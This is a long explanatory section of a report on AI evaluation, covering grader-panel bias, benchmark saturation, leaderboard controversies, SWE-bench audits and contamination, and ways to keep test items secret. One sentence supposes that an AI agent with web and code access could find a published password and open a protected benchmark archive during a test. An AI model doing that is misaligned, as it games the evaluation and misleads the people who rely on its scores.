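Using a panel of graders from different developers reduces the bias. If testers average the marks of four graders and only one is related to the model being tested, a 6.7-point lift shrinks to about 1.7. When every tested family has one grader on the panel, most of the advantage cancels out in the ranking. With the lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured, the most favoured family would gain only 1.25 points on the least favoured. But a new developer with no grader on the panel would have a disadvantage of one or two points against everyone else. When a panel was unbalanced because one grader shared a family with one of the two models being compared, its verdict differed from the balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons.

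Panels are less good at correcting mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine graders were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar graders would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent graders would have been expected to share fewer than one mistake. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time. The result was similar when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

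In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items, the best single grader on 71.8% and the average grader on 67.5%. On two other datasets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Earlier research by Pat Verga and co-authors found that panels of small, varied models did better than one large grader, but Kohli says this research compared panels with the average grader rather than the best. Because the panel beat the average grader by 4.5 points, a tester who doesn't know which grader is best still has good reason to use a panel, but three to five graders give most of the benefit.

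Choosing a grader from outside the tested families removes the direct lift a grader gives its own family, which was between 3 and 8 points in the experiment with four families. It doesn't remove the advantage of models that resemble the grader or learned from it. Goel and colleagues also found that this problem grows as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. The study didn't establish the cause, but shared training text and training on each other's answers are plausible causes.

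If all strong graders learn from much the same material, extra votes add little and shared biases are hard to detect. Most of the experiments in this section detect bias by comparing one grader with others, which would not reveal a preference they all share. Ansari and colleagues' measure, for example, would give zero if all eight models overvalued the same kind of answer. The panel would then agree on the wrong grade, and replacing one grader with another would not correct it. To detect a shared bias, testers need human marks or items whose answers a program can check.

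## What happened to public leaderboards and benchmarks in use

A benchmark with clean items and a fair grader can still stop being useful if the leading models all get nearly the same score. Researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured it in 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They started with 190 benchmarks that large AI developers had used in 61 release documents between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five documents and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others from research papers. They excluded BIG-bench because it had too little current leaderboard data.

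### How the survey measured saturation

For each benchmark, the researchers took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, both as fractions, and divided the gap by an estimate of its uncertainty:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

where n is the number of items. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues classed benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more as highly saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

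The √n in the formula is unusual, because an ordinary standard error divides by n. The researchers chose it to keep a few very large benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size, but it also makes scores look much less certain than they are. If the best model scores 92% on 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90%, the gap is almost five ordinary standard errors, so the two models clearly differ. Yet the index is 0.78, which classifies the benchmark as highly saturated.

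The figure of 29 depends on the choice of √n. When the researchers used n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Their order from least to most saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

The index can also be high when scores are low. If five models were all stuck at 30%, the index would be high even though the task was far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and say the available data are often not enough to tell it apart from saturation.

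### Age, size and secrecy

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included the other properties, age and the number of items were most consistently linked to saturation.

Small tests were more saturated than large ones, partly because the formula for the saturation index gives smaller tests higher values for the same scores. Scores of 92% and 90% give an index of 0.95 on a 400-item test and 0.78 on a 10,000-item test. The practical advice to use larger tests is still sound, since small tests are worse at separating models that are close in ability.

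Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding a test doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anything from 7% to 93%, so the survey can't show whether secrecy works. Secrecy is still unlikely to do much to prevent saturation, because it keeps items out of training data but can't stop models from getting better at the task.

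In a comparison of 14 benchmarks with 46 others, templates, which give items a fixed pattern, made no clear difference to saturation. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation but were too new for a fair comparison. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked items. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also almost two years older on average.

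If a sound benchmark is saturated, with the leading models all scoring near the top, those models may have mastered the task. School mathematics is a plausible example, since the leading models of 2024 did about as well on newly written problems as on GSM8K. A saturated benchmark can't help people choose between the leading models, but it can still show whether a small, cheap model has caught up with them.

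Testers retire some public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" tests on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. LiveCodeBench was designed to keep adding new programming problems, which helps protect it against leaks but doesn't necessarily make it harder.

### High on one ranking and low on another

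Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Yu and colleagues give the example of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. It started in early 2023, and about six months later even models with 13 billion parameters were winning more than 90% of the time. Xwin-LM-70B had narrowly overtaken GPT-4 for first place, but on Skill-Mix with k = 3, GPT-4 earned full marks three times as often as Xwin.

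The mismatches with the Open LLM Leaderboard attracted more attention, because Yu and colleagues took them as evidence of cramming. Falcon-180B-Chat and Tigerbot-70B-Chat both ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on the leaderboard but below it on Skill-Mix with GPT-4 as grader. Skill-Mix's lenient measure requires every skill but allows an answer to miss one of the points for topic, sense and length.

| Model | Full marks, k = 2 | Full marks, k = 3 | Lenient measure, k = 2 | Lenient measure, k = 3 |
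|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .28 | .02 | .28 | .05 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | .27 | .00 | .33 | .03 |
| Tigerbot-70B-Chat | .06 | .00 | .29 | .10 |

Falcon's deficit is negligible. It answered only 30 combinations, so a single extra success would have put it ahead at k = 2. Tigerbot earned full marks much less often than LLaMA-2 but did no worse on the lenient measure. It could apparently combine the skills about as well but lost points for straying from the topic, writing too many sentences or not making sense.

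It is still reasonable to suspect that some models were trained for the tests. When Hugging Face later explained why it was replacing the leaderboard's tests, it said that some developers had fine-tuned models on data that included TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks behind the 2023 ranking. But even without such training, a model can be good at picking the right answer and bad at following detailed writing instructions. The LLaMA-2 models had also received a slightly different prompt at some levels because it suited them better.

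Scale AI's new school mathematics problems are better evidence than the Skill-Mix rankings that some models were trained specifically to do well on benchmarks. The new problems kept the format of the old ones, yet several little-known models near the top of the leaderboard did worse on them. The Skill-Mix rankings show only that success on one kind of test didn't carry over to another.

### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

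In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard with six harder benchmarks because scores had levelled off and some of the old tests contained errors. In the GSM8K set-up, the program treated a colon as the end of the answer, which lowered the scores of many wordy models. Some models moved by as many as 59 places after the change, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

The leaderboard lasted about nine months. In March 2025 a user named burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that it was "completed, retired, dead". The post gives no formal reason, but it recommends a list of community leaderboards and says that sharing the work among them is more sustainable than "leaning on a single company". The tests' declining usefulness probably mattered as well. Two months later Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that saturated benchmarks were making it harder to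 tell which model was best, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. He suggested testing how well models act as agents and perform in particular uses.

Some users objected. One replied to the announcement, saying that the remaining leaderboards covered only the big providers' models, so small developers had no official figures to compare their own models with. The complaint had some basis, because the Open LLM Leaderboard had evaluated thousands of models, many of them versions that individuals had modified, while Chatbot Arena, the first site burtenshaw recommended, had ranked a few hundred.

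### Private tries at Chatbot Arena

Within weeks, Chatbot Arena had its own scandal, over a version of the new Llama 4 that Meta had customised to please voters. Meta entered this version in the Arena, but people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version to the ranking, according to a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

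*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then described a more general problem. A company could privately test many versions of a model on the Arena, which published a score only for the one the company released. The researchers examined about two million head-to-head comparisons involving 243 models, and found 27 private versions of Meta's models and 10 of Google's on the site under assumed names between January and March 2025. LMArena, which operates the site, didn't dispute the figure of 27 in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference repeats it.

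Part of any gain from this is luck, and the size of that part depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The top scorer among 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests. That estimate is close to the rough calculation above and much more believable than the simulated gains. An 11-point gain would still move a model up about six places near the top of the November 2026 ranking.

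Singh and colleagues also tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that this difference is within the margin of error. Such random variation makes selective publication a problem, because a company that sees both scores can keep the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

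LMArena's best argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, which shrinks the part of its lead that came from luck towards zero. LMArena also says that helping companies find their best version is good. But "best" here means the version the Arena's voters like most, and new votes from the same public can't correct a preference for, say, a chatty style. A rival that enters only one version doesn't get this chance to learn what voters like.

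The two sides also argued about who benefits from the public's votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, and that fully open-source models had received only 8.9%. LMArena answered that open models had received 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted models whose weights are free to download as a separate group, with 29.7%. The two groups together come to 38.6%.

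Developers with access to these data can train their models specifically to do well on Arena-style comparisons. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of training text. When 70% of the mixture came from the Arena, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with no Arena data, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model grader, so the result may not carry over to human voters. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the Arena's, but nobody has shown a gain of that size on the Arena itself.

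Several of the researchers who wrote the critique worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience as entrants prompted the study. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four, all tested for their experiments, but LMArena's figure includes vision models.

Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. The operators agreed to smaller changes, which were to say openly that any company may test several versions and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would also label its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. They did not agree to publish the scores of unreleased models, and Willison had already complained that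 the Arena's first replies on social media did not address this. Without those scores, readers can't tell how many versions a company tried before it reached the top.

### A public record of scores

In its next project, Hugging Face no longer ran all the tests itself. Its *Community Evals* (2026) describes a system in which each benchmark has its own leaderboard on the site and anyone can submit a score for any model. The benchmark's makers publish a file with the exact settings so that others can repeat the run, and a badge marks results that somebody has reproduced. The system launched in February 2026 with four benchmarks. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the site keeps a version history of submissions.

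In the same month, the EvalEval Coalition, a multi-institution research group that also produced the saturation survey, started Every Eval Ever to make reported results easier to compare. A model's scores often differ across its developer's documents, research papers and leaderboards, and the settings used to produce them are hard to find.

These projects address how results are reported, and Hugging Face admits that Community Evals won't stop saturation or training on test sets. Hugging Face also lets a model's authors hide results that others submit. The version history should record this, but most readers will only look at the leaderboard.

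### How two coding benchmarks failed

The best-documented case of a benchmark becoming less useful over time is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. It uses real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix is then judged by tests the model never sees, some of which check that the problem is gone and the others that everything else still works.

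Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three people per problem, and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. AI companies soon quoted the score in almost every major release. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score and advised others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

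At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't call for. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

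OpenAI audited these problems because its model kept failing them. Faulty tests make a model fail, so the sample should contain an unusually large share of them, and the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the 500. If the 362 problems outside the audit were sound and none of the 82 could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. That would leave little room for improvement above 80.9%, and may explain much of the slowdown.

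OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly when the project had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem in the benchmark for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini could reproduce a problem's description and the original fix when given only the problem's identification number.

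GPT-5 had access to the solutions while it asked the questions, so it could have given hints. OpenAI used another model to screen for hints and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The published examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model could recall or how many points this added to each model's score.

Contamination and faulty grading need different remedies. A test that rejects correct fixes lowers scores, and new problems won't help if their tests are just as bad. A leaked problem raises the score of any model trained on it, even if the tests are perfect. On SWE-bench Verified, the two problems made each other worse. When a test requires a particular function name, a model that has memorized the original fix passes, while a model that works out an equally good fix fails.

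### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's questioning method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which led the company to withdraw its recommendation in July 2026.

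This time an automatic filter looked at all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in detail, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The two audits are easy to confuse because their headline percentages have different bases:

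| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks that people examined | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Faulty, as a share of those examined | 59.4% | 70% to 87% |
| Faulty, as a share of all tasks | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

The higher share for SWE-Bench Pro doesn't prove that it was the worse benchmark, because in that audit OpenAI screened every task and also counted tests that were too lenient. These raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

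By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks had other kinds of faults, most of which make a correct fix likely to fail. The best model failed fewer than 20% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least a fifth of these faulty ones. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or seen some of the original fixes, or the engineers may have been too strict. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch notes for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 warned of evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. The July retraction was based on faulty tasks rather than memorisation.

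OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, and its audits influence which scores its rivals can advertise. It used its own models to choose the problems in the first audit and to question its competitors' models. There is no sign that it rigged the results, and it criticised a benchmark it had made and reported contamination in its own model. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings without the verdict on each task. Nobody else can therefore check the verdicts or recalculate old scores excluding the broken tasks. Recalculating them might show whether the faults ever changed the models' ranking.

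### The case for an audit trail

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would record who reviewed the items, what they found and what they removed. It would also list any requirements needed to pass the tests but missing from the questions, the checks for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers would get a separate score for that part.

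His example is an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director has no way of knowing that some of the passes may come from memory, or that the benchmark's makers have disowned it. A footnote would help a little, and some companies now include one. In its notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says its memorisation checks flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. But the headline score stays the same, and most buyers will see only that.

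Ganhotra also wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks, which have started to fill the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement gave a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no scores for other companies' models and no account of how OpenAI had built or checked the test. Outsiders can't look for faults in such a test as they can in a public one.

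The obstacle is cost. Few university groups could afford the more than 7,000 separate reviews by software engineers that it took to build SWE-bench Verified and audit both it and its replacement. AI agents are making such reviews cheaper. In the second audit, they found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers, although they missed some lenient tests. A small group could have agents screen every item and pay people to check only the suspicious ones. It should also have people check a random sample of the rest, to find what the agents miss.

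### Who pays for independent testing

Much of the money and material for outside testing in late 2026 comes from companies with an interest in the results. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, sells evaluations to AI labs. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Arena and the data company Scale AI as private evaluators because both hide some or all of their testing process. The main critique of Chatbot Arena came partly from one of the companies it ranks, and OpenAI carried out both SWE-bench audits.

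Artificial Analysis depends on outside companies for some of its tests. In October 2026 it released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that tests with private items or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, the first time they have been the majority. One of these, FrontierCode 2.0, belongs to Cognition, which sells AI programming agents. It counts for 15% of the index, so a difference of about seven points on this test moves the index by one point. At the launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57.

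Cognition uses programming models and has good reason to want an accurate measure of them, so the test isn't necessarily biased, but readers can't check. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate index for cyber defence with IBM, Nvidia, Vercel and Collinear AI as partners, some of which contributed tests. The announcement doesn't say who pays for the work.

Good tests are also hard to make, no matter who funds them. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Nathan Lambert (2026) observes that raising a model's scores is expensive, but developers understand how to do it much better than anyone understands how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best models. Independent groups have to hire people with the same rare skills as the companies they test, usually with far less money.

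Universities and public funders provide part of the alternative. The saturation survey had support from British, German, EU and American public bodies, among others. But one of its senior authors also had funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and some members of the coalition behind it had worked on models or evaluations that the survey covered. The researchers disclose all of this, and a grant doesn't give a company control over the findings. Still, these ties show how far the field is from the disinterested research groups that Yu and colleagues had in mind in 2023.

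## Ways to keep a shared test secret, fresh and open to audit

Anyone who runs a test for the public has to decide who may see the items and when. In the simplest methods, testers leave the items on the web and ask developers not to train on them. In the most elaborate, they run the test inside sealed hardware, which hides the items from the developer and the model from the tester.

### Marker strings and passwords

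A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file. A developer can search the training text for the code and delete each document that contains it. BIG-bench introduced one in 2022, and many later benchmarks included its code in their own canary strings so that a filter for BIG-bench's code would catch them too. The method takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers run the filter.

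Canary strings have a poor record. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) notes that in 2023 OpenAI found BIG-bench too contaminated to use at all. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on LessWrong, lists five models that have reproduced BIG-bench's string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These models almost certainly trained on some text containing the string, though it may have been a blog post about testing rather than the benchmark itself. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary strings and uses other methods. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says Google's approach is stronger because it removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the string is there. According to the post, however, this approach misses any benchmark Google didn't think to exclude. A developer could filter for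 both canary strings and benchmark questions.

The string can also help detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and its private items. A program then searches each model's output for the string, allowing for small errors. If a model reproduces it and the model's developer never had access to the public files, the private items have probably leaked. But few developers could prove that they never collected a public web page. A separate string for the private items would signal a leak much more clearly.

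Jacovi and colleagues recommend that test makers put the items in a password-protected archive, publish the password beside it, and use a licence that forbids sharing an unlocked version. A person can open the archive in seconds, but the programs that collect web pages for training normally can't. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some of these programs unpack compressed files automatically. The proposal assumes that developers are honest, and Jacovi and colleagues don't measure how much contamination a password prevents. One person who posts the opened file can undo the protection. An AI agent that can browse the web and run code might also find the password and open the archive during a test.

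### Private items, limited attempts and scheduled replacement

A private split is a part of a test that its makers don't publish. A host either runs the models on it or hides only the answers and scores the ones developers submit. Hiding only the answers protects the test less, because the questions can still end up in training text and a developer can have people answer them. In both cases the public has to trust the host.

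Hosting also costs money for as long as the test is in use, and researchers often don't submit because it takes extra work. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five leaderboards with hidden answers and found that, for an average of about four models per leaderboard, researchers had reported scores on the practice items instead of submitting results.

Hosts can limit how often a developer submits, since every score reveals a little about the hidden items. The limit has to apply to the whole company, not to each account. This requires identity checks, which make it harder for the public to take part. Kaggle's contests show little overfitting, which is consistent with such limits working, but hiding the answers could also explain it.

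The host can limit the damage from any leak by retiring and publishing some items on a schedule and adding new ones. The main cost is writing the replacements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* roughly estimated that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Replacing the whole set every year would cost about as much each year.

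Replacing test items also makes scores harder to compare. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of solving a random item, and each takes a different random set of 100. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 6.5 points. If both take the same 100 items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.6 points. A host can link scores across rounds by keeping some items, but those items then have longer to leak.

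### Hidden marks that training leaves behind

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a test's wording that can later reveal whether a model trained on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks as follows:

1. Before each new token, a secret key and the two previous tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green".
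2. The rewording model gives green tokens a bonus, so it chooses them more than half of the time.
3. To check a suspect model, the tester feeds it the reworded questions and records the token it considers most likely at each point.
4. The tester counts how many of these predictions are green.

One reworded question reads: "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" Of its tokens, 73% are green, but a reader without the key would see nothing odd. A model that has never seen the questions should predict green tokens about half of the time. If G of its N predictions are green, the result lies

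z = (2G − N) / √N

standard deviations above chance. With enough text, a slight bias is convincing. In one contaminated model, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, which gives a z of 13.

Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and added the three watermarked benchmarks 0 to 16 times. The table gives the gain in accuracy and the p-value, which is the chance of a green count at least this high in a model that never saw the questions.

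| Times added | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

The method did not flag a model trained without the benchmarks. It is the best measured of the methods for protecting a test, and it detects contamination at roughly the level where scores start to rise. But it needs a long test. With a tenth of ARC-Easy's text and the same bias per token, the p-value after four additions would be about 0.16, which is too high to count as evidence of contamination.

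The method has other limits. Some questions, especially in mathematics, lost their meaning when reworded. For a closed model, the developer has to run the check. A developer who wants to cheat can reword the questions again. Sander and colleagues say they designed the method mainly for accidental contamination.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes an alternative. The test's makers create several watermarked versions of each item, publish one, and later check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones. The paper compared this method with Sander and colleagues' test, using a weaker watermark and four copies of each item in the training text. STAMP found significant evidence of contamination, while Sander and colleagues' test did not (p-values of 0.61 and 0.13).

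### Testing a closed model without revealing the items

A private test is no longer fully private once someone runs a closed model on it, because the tester must send each item to the developer's servers in readable form. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues advised researchers to refuse to test closed models unless the company let them exclude their data from training.

Some companies now offer to keep few or no records of customers' prompts. If a company keeps no log, nobody can later add it to the training data by mistake. However, outsiders can't check that the company has kept its promise. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), half of whom are at Google, accept in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging systems can fail by accident.

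If a model's weights are free to download, the tester can avoid the developer's servers. Epoch AI, the research group that made FrontierMath, ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, "for data security". According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that service failed so often that Epoch used only 100 random problems instead of 290. The smaller sample made the sampling error about 1.7 times as large.

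For closed models, *TRUCE* (2024) describes giving both the model and the test to a trusted third party, or to a secure enclave. An enclave is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues developed the enclave approach into a procedure:

1. One side rents an enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on. That side can switch it off but has no other special powers.
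2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint of the published source code.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the items, over encrypted connections. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall scores to the tester and shuts down.

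Trask and colleagues report that the procedure adds less than 5% to the computing required. They used it to run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on part of the private AILuminate safety benchmark, which belongs to the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on a private set of prompts about harmful content. A 2024 trial had used only five test items and GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

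The pilot shows that a company will put a commercial model into such a system, though Google used one of its smaller models and so risked less than it would have with its best one. The method also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together to break the encryption. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the secrecy of the items depended on the chip makers and the software. Using another company's cloud would reassure the tester more, but Google would then have to trust that company's machines with its weights.

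An enclave also doesn't show whether the model inside is the one the public can buy. A developer could upload a specially tuned version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a company could prove its model's score on a private dataset. It would use a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, which doesn't reveal the private data used. The company could also publish a fingerprint of the data. The proof shows only that the score was computed correctly, so people still have to judge the questions. The paper notes that such a score means nothing by itself, because readers don't know what the dataset contains.

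### PeerBench and the question of who runs the test

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that AI tests should work more like supervised university entrance exams. Their proposed system, PeerBench, has a changing pool of secret items written by many independent contributors. A contributor writes a small test with a scoring program and registers a fingerprint of both, so that nobody can change them afterwards. The contributor then runs every registered model on the test, only once each. At least three randomly chosen reviewers see parts of the test as images, which are hard to copy, and rate its quality from −1 to 2.

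When a new test joins the pool, the server retires a worthless one, or the oldest if none are worthless. It then publishes the retired test with all the answers, scores and reviews. Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if the platform catches them cheating.

Each test counts towards a model's score with the weight

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)},

where q is the average quality rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation. This formula has a flaw. If reviewers give a test an average rating of −0.5 but its contributor has a reputation of 200, the weight is 0.25, so a test that reviewers consider bad still counts. Reviewers also earn their reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which penalises someone who is alone in noticing a real mistake. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as one option that is open to change.

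Deciding when to test models is a harder problem. The fairest exam gives every model the same new items on the same day and never uses them again, but developers then have to wait for the next date, and contributors have to keep producing new tests. PeerBench's prototype mostly scores models on request instead, so a company's second model may face items that the company's servers received when the first was tested. Wohnig and colleagues call the second model's early score preliminary and expect it to become fair once those items have left the pool. They also propose holding some exams on fixed dates and recording which kind of exam produced each score.

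PeerBench also requires trust, because contributors know their own items and could pass them to a developer. The platform relies on comparisons between contributors, random checks and the threat of losing a deposit to discourage this. The proposal is a position paper that calls for more research on whether these incentives would work.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing neutral body, such as MLCommons or the US standards agency NIST, host the tests, paid for by modest fees and public money. MLCommons already holds AILuminate's private items and runs MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on data that never leaves the institution holding it. But MLCommons is not completely separate from the industry, since its staff wrote up the enclave pilot with Google staff.

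### Who had access to FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, press coverage said its problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The LessWrong post that started the dispute in January 2025 reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email.

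Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and it had all the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch was still preparing this set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors couldn't study them as OpenAI could. Epoch apologised for not having told the contributors, and said its contract had kept it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3.

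Epoch also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong told Epoch to get this in writing, but one contributor asked how anyone would check even a written promise. Others were more concerned that a company with the problems effectively has unlimited submissions, because it can test every small experimental model on them and keep whatever changes raise the score. If Epoch alone had held the problems, OpenAI would have received only an occasional score for a finished model.

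Some commenters thought the harm was small, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that the released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't prove misconduct, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model on a different selection of problems and may have given it more computing time.

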